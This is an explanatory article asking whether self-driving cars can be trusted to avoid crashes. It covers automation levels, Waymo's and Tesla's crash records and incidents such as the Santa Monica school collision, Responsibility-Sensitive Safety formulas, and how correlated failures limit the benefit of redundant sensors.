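# Can self-driving cars be trusted to avoid crashes?

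## What is a self-driving car, and what would it mean to trust one?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to drive in traffic without a human driver. The sensors are usually a mix of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software combines their readings into a model of the road, predicts where other people and vehicles will go, and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. As of late 2026, several companies run such cars as taxis in American and Chinese cities, with nobody at the wheel. Advertisers and newspapers also use "self-driving" for cars whose owners have to watch the road the whole time, which causes a good deal of confusion about safety.

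### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The most important distinction for safety is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but a driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time. From Level 3 up, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. In ordinary usage, "driver assistance" includes Level 2, though SAE reserves the term for Level 1, where the system controls either steering or speed. A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS).

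The upper levels differ in what happens when the system can't continue. In an early wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a person at Level 3 has to respond when the system requests intervention. At Level 4, the system must handle the situation even if nobody responds. At Level 5, it would drive in any conditions a human driver could manage. Today's driverless taxis are Level 4.

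Despite its name, Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a system that changes lanes, follows a route and turns at junctions on almost any road. The same page warns that these features don't make the car autonomous and that the driver is responsible for its speed and control at all times. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, adds that drivers may have to step in on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. Tesla also claims that cars using the system have seven times fewer collisions. That figure measures the software together with a driver who is there to catch its mistakes, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

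Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs an automated driving system. A passenger hails the car with an app and rides in it like any taxi, but the driver's seat is empty and nobody aboard has to watch the road. The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* distinguishes safety monitors from remote operators. A safety monitor rides in the car and can grab the wheel, while a remote operator works from an office, connected to the car only by a data link, and can send it advice or approve its planned actions. A car without a safety monitor may well have a remote operator.

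The levels apply to a system in use, so the same model of car can count as driver assistance in one setting and automated driving in another. For example, the public version of Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and carries passengers in Austin as a Level 4 taxi. Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human test drivers in places where it lacks a driverless permit. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has eight Cybercab crash reports. Four are filed under automated driving systems and four under Level 2 driver assistance, so a combined total mixes two kinds of driving.

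### The operating domain

No company offers a car that drives itself everywhere. Makers design each system for particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, which together form its operating domain. Engineers call this the "operational design domain", or ODD, and Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature is meant to function.

Waymo's domain shrank in November 2026. The company had been taking passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. After three of its cars drove into a freeway construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways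 after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), but kept serving city streets. The DMV had in effect judged the same cars unsafe on freeways but not on city streets.

Companies usually widen a domain in stages, as Waymo described in its announcements of summer 2026. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it planned to carry its own employees without a driver before opening the service to the public. In Dallas, it opened city streets to everyone in August and said that driverless testing on freeways would be the final step before it took passengers there. The growth can still be quick. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the company was making this expansion within a week.

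A safety record holds only for the domain in which the company collected it, because a crash rate is an average over particular miles. On the benchmarks that Waymo uses, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive, human drivers in San Francisco are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix. A company could therefore improve its national average merely by driving a larger share of its miles in Phoenix.

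Waymo's published comparison also has limits. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the comparison covers five metropolitan areas, while the company now operates in fifteen. The results may carry over to Nashville or Denver, but that needs a separate argument. Tesla's driverless record is narrower still. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers about 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, of which 862,000 were at night and only 113,000 in rain. Roughly 95% of the miles were in three Texas cities. Speeds were also low, since Tesla kept the driverless service to surface streets and parking lots. Even a crash-free record under those conditions would be almost no evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a wet motorway at 65 miles per hour.

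Some of a domain's boundaries are easy to enforce, because software can reject a trip that leaves the map. Weather and temporary changes are harder to handle. A street well inside the map can flood or become a building site between trips, and the car then has to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for.

### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American robotaxi operator. UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas* gives the company's own figures from October, which are 15 metropolitan areas and more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Official data support that order of magnitude. In California alone, the state's utilities regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

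Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of September, and the ten largest city fleets add up to at least 3,600. By the end of June, the company had counted 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, though there may be no rider either. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger.

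Tesla is growing fast from a small base. In November, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars still have supervising drivers. Texas's public register of driverless vehicles held 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on 17 November, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that registration doesn't mean a car is carrying riders. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that the register held 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of the month, and that riders had logged 518 of them.

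Miles driven give a better comparison of the companies' scale. Waymo was already driving over 4 million miles a week when it published its 170-million-mile safety update. Tesla drove fewer driverless miles in the nine months to mid-October than Waymo did in one such week.

Amazon's Zoox is the other American company often mentioned. In China, the main operators are Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go.

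### What a crash rate is

A crash count alone is close to useless when fleets differ so much in size. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles in its first year and has 4 crashes. Its rate is 4 ÷ 2, or 2 crashes per million miles. The next year it drives 8 million miles and has 12 crashes. The number of crashes has tripled, but the rate has fallen to 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5 crashes per million miles. Some companies, including Tesla, instead divide miles by collisions, which in this example gives one crash every 500,000 miles in the first year and one every 667,000 in the next. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly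 900,000 miles each, so one crash per million miles is about one per lifetime of driving.

A human crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If human drivers have 100 two-car collisions and 50 single-car crashes over 100 million miles, that is 150 crashes, or 1.5 per million miles, but 250 crashed vehicles, or 2.5 per million miles. A self-driving taxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in a collision, whoever is driving the other car, so its rate should be compared with the 2.5. Compared with the 1.5, a fleet that drove exactly as people do would look two-thirds worse than they are. Waymo's benchmarks avoid this mistake by using crashed-vehicle rates.

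A crash rate also needs to specify how severe a crash must be to count. Operators of automated driving systems must report even minor contact to NHTSA if it causes damage, whereas most records of human crashes begin with a police report. Of the collisions that Waymo reported and for which it could estimate the change in speed, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing these collisions with police-reported human crashes would be misleading, so analysts prefer to compare crashes that caused injuries or inflated airbags.

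### Four things people mean by trust

People who ask whether a driverless car deserves trust may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

The most demanding kind of trust is that the car will never crash. No vehicle on a shared road can meet that standard, because someone else can always hit it. In two of the four crashes in Tesla's Cybercab service in Austin, the Cybercab was standing still. Another vehicle backed into one at the exit of a parking lot, and a pickup truck rear-ended the other. No number of crash-free miles could prove that a car will never crash, though a single crash would disprove it.

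More modestly, trusting the car could mean expecting it to crash less often than human drivers do. Testing this means comparing crash rates, which takes many miles of driving and a human benchmark from the same kinds of road. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. But this compares averages, and the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

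A third meaning of trust is that the car does not cause crashes that a careful driver would avoid. Imagine that people crash 4 times per million miles and a driverless fleet only twice, but both times the driverless car hits something any attentive person would have seen. The fleet's crash rate is half that of people, but a passenger would still have good reason to feel uneasy. The other two Austin crashes look more like this. One Cybercab, with a safety monitor on board, drove into a large water-filled pothole at 5 miles per hour. Another, with a passenger inside, went over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb. Nobody was hurt in any of the four Austin crashes, and a crash rate counts them all equally.

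An investigator has to examine cases individually to judge how carefully a car drives, using video, speeds and a description of what each party did. Legal fault is a poor substitute, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind, and the law will blame the other driver. Counting only crashes is also inadequate, because many mistakes cause no harm. Waymo lost access to freeways in California because of incidents in construction zones. By the company's account, these involved no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to its crash rate. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard" to the workers there.

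Finally, people may be asking whether they can rely on the maker's evidence. A car could be very safe even if its maker's statistics were unreliable, and an unsafe car's maker could publish reliable ones. Whether the evidence can be relied on depends on whether outsiders can see what the company counted and repeat the count. Waymo's safety data come from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes a list of the report numbers so that researchers can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison with human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

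Tesla's figures are harder to check. For supervised Full Self-Driving, the company estimates an American average from federal data, then splits it between highways and other roads using proportions from its own fleet. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions may make the average too high or too low. Its driverless total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard. For the four Cybercab crashes with test drivers, two of which caused injuries, Tesla redacted the written accounts as confidential business information, so the public file doesn't show what the car did or who was at fault.

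## What has to go right for the car to avoid a crash?

A driverless taxi is travelling down a residential street, and a child is about to run out from between two stopped cars. To avoid hitting her, the taxi has to be somewhere it can drive safely and work out its own position. It then has to detect the child, recognise what she is, track her movement, predict where she will go, choose a safe and lawful response, and brake or steer in time. Before she appears, it should already have allowed for the chance that someone was hidden between the cars. It also has to detect any failure in its own equipment throughout. A mistake in any of these tasks can cause a crash, though the child may stop or the car may have room to spare.

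### Following the child through the system

The car first has to be inside its operating domain. In California this is partly a legal matter. With a regulatory filing, Waymo included a statement and map of its domain, which the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025. The car fails this requirement if it drives on as normal in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as when fog or a burst water main has changed a mapped street since the morning. Waymo had trouble with freeway construction well before California's ban in November 2026. It paused freeway rides that May to deal with the problem, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026).

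Many automated driving systems find their position by matching kerbs, walls and lane markings against a detailed stored map. A one-metre error can put the car in the wrong lane, and an outdated map can lead it somewhere cars aren't meant to drive. Autonet's *Robotaksi Waymo zalutao na prugu, prestravljeni putnik pobjegao iz vozila pred vlakom* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that took a wrong turn with a passenger aboard and drove along light-rail tracks. The car stopped on the tracks, the passenger ran, and an approaching train stopped in time. The tracks were less than a year old and there had been recent construction nearby, so experts suspected that the changes had disrupted the car's navigation, which is plausible but not established.

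A car that fails to detect an object in its path drives into it as if it weren't there. According to Fox News, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 into reports of Waymos hitting gates, chains and parked cars, and closed it in July 2025. Chains are hard to detect because they reflect few laser pulses and fill few pixels in a camera image. But hitting one doesn't prove that the sensors missed it, because the software may have discarded the reading. It has to discard many faint readings, such as those from spray and exhaust, or the car would keep braking hard for nothing and might get hit from behind. If it discards too many, though, it may ignore a child's leg showing below a bumper.

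The software then has to label the object and link successive readings into a track, which gives its speed and direction. A child can look like a litter bin from a distance, but the car has to allow for the chance that a child will run into the road. The software can also label an object correctly but lack an important detail, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked Waymo's remote assistance staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

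Prediction is harder still, because the child hasn't yet decided what to do. Software usually considers several possible paths and estimates how likely each one is. When prediction fails, a car can detect an object clearly and still hit it, because the software predicted that the object would be somewhere else. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup that a tow truck was pulling across a turning lane, and hit it. Minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Ferra.ru's *Самоуправляемые автомобили Waymo дважды столкнулись с одним и тем же грузовиком*. Cars with the same software can repeat each other's odd mistakes, which human drivers rarely do. Waymo had updated the software in its whole fleet by 12 January 2024.

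Even with a correct prediction, the car can choose the wrong action. Some of the Waymos that illegally passed school buses had first slowed or stopped for them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A lawful action can also be unsafe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car that has priority at a green light but still has to brake because another car is stuck in the junction. The paper's rule is that drivers may give right of way but may not take it by force.

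Finally, the car has to detect its own faults and switch to a fallback, such as stopping in a safe place. Mud may cover a camera or a brake may respond too weakly, and without a warning, the software keeps driving as if the camera or brake were working normally. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, distinguish functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works. Self-monitoring is far better suited to functional faults. A camera that goes dark is easy to detect, but if every part works as designed and the planner steers the car into a gap that is too small, there may be nothing to trigger an alarm.

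### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, separate programs handle these jobs and pass explicit results to one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the usual division into sensing, planning and acting. The perception program might report a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, moving from left to right at 3 metres per second. The prediction program uses that to work out the pedestrian's likely paths, and the planner chooses the car's speed and path.

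This makes a failure easier to find. Suppose the car hits the child. Engineers can replay its recordings and look at what each program passed on. If she never appeared in the list of objects, perception failed. If the list included her but her predicted path ended at the kerb, the problem was prediction. If her predicted path crossed the car's and the car kept going, they should look at the planner. The Austin incident is similarly easy to understand because the records include both the car's query and the worker's answer.

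In an end-to-end design, engineers train one neural network to turn sensor readings into a path or into steering and braking commands. Training relies largely on recordings of driving and adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output resembles what good drivers did. One advantage is that engineers don't have to decide in advance what information perception should pass on. A modular system's list of objects might include the child's position and speed but omit that she is waving to a friend across the road. An end-to-end network can take the wave into account if it has learned to do so in training.

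After a crash, the cause can be hard to find because engineers may have only the recording that went into the network and the command that came out. They can change the recording, for instance by removing the parked car or making the child appear half a second earlier, and see whether the command changes. This shows what influences the network, but not necessarily which step went wrong, because the network may have no separate steps. Developers can also train the network to report the objects it detects. But even if the child appears on the passenger's screen, the part of the network that controls the brakes may not have used her position.

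The two designs also differ in how engineers fix them. In a modular system, a team can correct the prediction program and test it separately before trying the whole car. To fix an end-to-end network, the team will usually train it on more examples, which may also change how it drives in unrelated situations. But a planner is hard to test in isolation in either design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that recorded data can test sensing quite well but can't show how other road users would respond to what the planner does.

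Recordings of human driving also contain little safety-critical behaviour, which makes it hard to learn realistic emergency responses from data alone (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*). That paper is about computer models of human drivers, but a network that learns to drive by imitation has the same problem. Its training data may include thousands of hours of driving on ordinary streets but very few cases of a child running into the road.

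The two designs can be combined. A learned planner can propose a path, and a simpler program with fixed rules can reject it if it brings the car too close to something. But the checking program depends on an explicit perception stage to locate the child, so if that stage fails to detect her, the program won't reject a path that comes too close to her.

### Stopping distance

Once the child is in view, the car still travels at full speed while the driver or software reacts, and then it needs more distance to brake. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

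At 40 mph, a car covers 17.9 metres every second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, it needs 17.9² ÷ 14, or about 23 metres, to stop once it starts braking. A reaction time of 0.5 seconds adds 9 metres, for a total of about 32. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 27 metres, for a total of about 50. At the point where a driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds has stopped, one who reacts in 1.5 seconds is still going at about 35 mph.

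Within that half second, the car has to detect the child, track her for long enough to establish that she is moving, predict her path, choose to brake, and build up pressure in the brakes. A computer that reacts fast loses its advantage if it takes a second to distinguish a child from a shadow.

Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph cuts it from 23 metres to under 6. The car therefore has to choose a speed that allows for what it can't see. If a child could come out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to react can stop in time only if it is going at about 12 mph or less. Even better cameras couldn't see through the van, so the car has to slow down before the child appears.

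### The Santa Monica collision

A case of this kind occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned a corner and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. These preliminary facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car.

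NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation, describes the scene slightly differently. In its account, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and several other double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and more children were nearby. The difference matters because a queue at a stop sign may call for a different degree of care than a row of parents letting children out. NHTSA is investigating whether the car kept to the speed limits and drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

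Waymo presented the collision as evidence of its technology's benefits. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters for the child because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

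This limited claim is plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 14 takes about 1.3 metres and slowing to 6 takes about 3.6. The human in Waymo's comparison would therefore have started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car did. That difference isn't surprising, since the car's computer monitors every direction.

But the comparison starts with the human already driving at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Axios that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route (*Robot vs. human*, 2026). The same article reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, said Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

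A rough calculation supports Koopman's point. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with each metre travelled. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of only 15², or 225. So if the Waymo had been going at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone it had just left, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A human who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would still have hit her at roughly 10 mph if driving at 15 mph, but would have stopped in time from 10 mph. The real braking won't have been perfectly constant and the published speeds are approximate, so we can't be sure the Waymo would have stopped in time from 15 mph. Still, driving 2 mph slower might have helped as much as the car's fast reaction did.

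A slower car would also have given the girl more time to get out of its way. She came from the Waymo's left and it hit her with its front right, so she had already crossed most of its width.

Waymo didn't say which model produced the figure of 14 mph. Its established model, NIEON, mainly estimates when an unimpaired driver with eyes on the danger would react. The Santa Monica dispute calls for a model that can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and so avoids a conflict, a situation that ends in a crash unless someone brakes, steers or waits. Waymo (2026) says that ReD (Reference Driver), a model it introduced in June, can do this.

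It would still need testing on a case like this one. Schumann and colleagues, who developed the underlying model with Waymo researchers, compared it with human behaviour in three emergencies: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two, then tried it unchanged on the third. None of the emergencies involved a pedestrian, so a good match in these tests is some reason to trust the model's account of how people respond to other cars, but little evidence of how slowly a careful person drives past a school.

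### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers have tried to define "careful" driving precisely. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. The car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where it can't see, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

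The simplest rule sets a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. During its reaction time, the rear car might even be speeding up. It then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. The minimum distance is the gap that just prevents a collision in this bad case:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \rho v_r + \frac{a_r\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

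The symbols are:

- $d_{\min}$: the minimum safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- $v_r$ and $v_f$: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- $\rho$: the rear car's response time
- $a_r$: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- $b_r$: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- $b_f$: the hardest braking it expects from the front car
- $\max(0, \ldots)$: an instruction to use zero if the result is negative

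The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

Suppose both cars are going at 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at 7 m/s² or more. The front car can brake at up to 9 m/s². The four terms are 8.95 + 0.25 + 25.5 − 17.8, so the minimum gap is about 17 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it would be about 42 metres.

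When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response" under RSS. It must keep its acceleration within the assumed limit while it reacts, then brake at the assumed rate until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never run into the one ahead, if the assumptions hold. A gap can't go from safe to zero in an instant, and when it first reaches the minimum, the rear car still has just enough room to react and stop. They extend the proof to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and show that if everyone on the road followed the rules, nobody would crash.

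The proof depends on the assumed values. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 9, the required gap is nearly 19 metres, and a car following at 17 metres could hit it. An engineer could allow for extremely hard braking, but then the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In this example, that would double the gap to about 35 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values because those values determine how much danger the car may treat as unreasonable to expect.

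The proof also assumes that the car's measurements are correct. Suppose the formula requires a gap of 17 metres, and the real gap is 14 but the sensors report 18. The car does nothing, although it is 3 metres too close. If the sensors miss the front car, there is no gap to check. RSS can show that a planner follows its rules, but it can't correct sensing errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with those separately and propose using independent sensing systems to catch them.

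RSS doesn't settle the argument over Santa Monica either. It requires a car to plan for people it can't see, but lets the car rule out some behaviour as unreasonable, such as a hidden pedestrian darting into its path. The limits on reasonable behaviour can vary with the place and with who has priority. A speed of 17 mph may be acceptable if the rules let a car assume that children behind stopped vehicles will stay there, but the car has to go more slowly if it must assume that a child may run out near a school at drop-off time. Koopman and Waymo disagree about a very similar assumption, and a proof can't settle which assumption to use.

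Even a correct proof covers only crashes that the car is responsible for. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car will hit them, even though it may have done nothing wrong under RSS.

### The limit of the car's control

A car can also do everything right and still get hit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway. One of them could swerve into it whatever it does, and the only way for a car to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked.

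Other people seem to cause most of Waymo's crashes. The television station Arizona's Family collected police reports on 71 crashes in the Phoenix area, and officers had found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of them. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that the count left out cases in which a Waymo's confused driving made other vehicles crash without the Waymo touching them, and that the station found at least one. A driver who isn't at fault may still have had a chance to avoid the crash, so the 87% may include crashes the Waymo could have avoided.

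In some crashes, the self-driving car had almost no chance of avoiding the collision. In Tempe on 18 January 2026, a driver ran a red light and hit a second car, and the impact pushed both into the sides of two Waymos. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports that the only passenger in the Waymos was unhurt, but the driver of the second car had life-threatening injuries.

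Surveillance video of a similar crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 shows a truck hitting two Waymos at high speed while they were stopped at an intersection, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3: PD*, Waymo says the truck was going over 80 mph on a 35-mph road when it struck one of the Waymos at a traffic light. The impact pushed that car into the second Waymo, in the next lane, and it also hit the vehicle behind. But police have said only that speed may have contributed, and The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* cites a local report that they had no estimate of the truck's speed.

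If Waymo's figure is right, the truck was travelling about 36 metres a second and would have needed about 91 metres to stop. Until it was about 91 metres from the junction, its driver could still have stopped in time. After that, the waiting Waymo had about two and a half seconds to detect that the truck wasn't braking and get out of its way, with one vehicle behind it and another alongside.

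## How reliable must each part be if all of them have to work?

Small failure rates add up when a car needs many things to go right. Suppose it avoids a crash only if ten conditions hold, and each holds in 99.9% of conflicts. If the conditions fail independently, all ten hold in 0.999¹⁰ of conflicts, or about 99.0%, so the car crashes in about 1% of them.

If a car encounters 1,000 conflicts per million miles and fails to avoid a crash in about 1% of them, it will crash about 10 times per million miles. To reduce that to one crash, it would have to meet each condition about 99.99% of the time. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real car.

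When failure rates are this small, the overall rate is close to their sum, so the least reliable condition matters most. Suppose nine conditions each hold in 99.99% of conflicts and the tenth in only 99%. The failure rates add up to 1.09%, or about 11 crashes per million miles. Making the first nine perfect would only reduce that to 10, while raising the tenth to 99.9% would reduce it to about 2.

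### Where the simple product goes wrong

Multiplying the ten rates assumes that the conditions fail independently. A version without that assumption is:

$$P(\text{all hold}) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \cdots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1,\ldots,A_9)$$

Here $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is the probability that the second condition holds in conflicts where the first one does, and so on. Engineers rarely know these conditional probabilities. They test parts separately, and multiplying the results can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

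A car looks safer than it is if its parts were tested in easier conditions than real conflicts. A detector might find 99.9% of all pedestrians but only 99% of those who run out from behind a van, and conflicts involve a higher proportion of pedestrians like these. A prediction program may also do well in tests that give it exact positions but worse in the car, where the positions it receives jump about by half a metre.

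The 1% estimate overstates the danger if the car's failures overlap. Suppose all ten conditions fail in the same conflicts, perhaps because only heavy rain at night causes failures. The car then crashes in 0.1% of conflicts instead of 1%, or once per million miles instead of 10 times.

Later stages can also make up for errors in earlier ones. If the software mistakes a child for a litter bin but brakes anyway, the error does no harm. If it detects her late, the car may still stop because it was already going slowly. Slow driving also prevents some conflicts, and halving the number of conflicts reduces crashes as much as halving the failure rate of all ten conditions.

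Many errors have no effect. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and argues that an error that doesn't affect safety shouldn't count as a failure. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 40 mph moves about 60 centimetres during the missing frame, and the tracking software can fill the gap.

A run of errors is more serious than a single one. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the software misplaces an oncoming car in frame after frame, it can misjudge that car's speed and turn into its path. The paper therefore tries to limit the rate of dangerous sequences of errors. Engineers can't find that rate by multiplying the error rates of single frames, because consecutive frames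 show almost the same scene, and whatever hid an object in one will probably hide it in the next. If software misses an object in 1% of frames, multiplying would wrongly suggest that ten misses in a row are practically impossible.

### Backups and shared failures

If a car has a backup channel, meaning a second complete route from sensor to detection, it fails to detect an obstacle only when both channels miss it. If each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if 5% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, both miss the same obstacle about once in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

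In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. The cause might be a shared power supply, an outdated map or spray from a lorry. When the car needs every part to work, failures that happen together lead to fewer crashes than the same failures happening separately, but a backup is no help if it fails at the same time as the part it is meant to replace.

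Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximate formula for two equally reliable channels:

$$p_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate of each channel and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With $p$ = 0.001 and $\rho$ = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.000001, so nearly all the risk of joint failure comes from the correlation. Making each channel ten times as reliable would then reduce joint failures only about tenfold, to 1 in 200,000, rather than the hundredfold expected if the channels were independent.

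Gottschalk and his colleagues also measured how often neural networks make the same mistakes, by training pairs of them to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Using two different network designs hardly changed the correlation. Giving each network its own training images lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would prevent only about 40% of the first one's failures.

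They reduced the correlation to zero by penalising shared errors during training, but the individual networks became less accurate. To imitate different sensors, they also gave networks views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions, which made the errors less correlated but still not independent. These were toy problems on which some networks got a third of the photographs wrong, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so the figure of 0.6 shouldn't be applied to a real car. But the experiments are a good reason not to assume independence without evidence.

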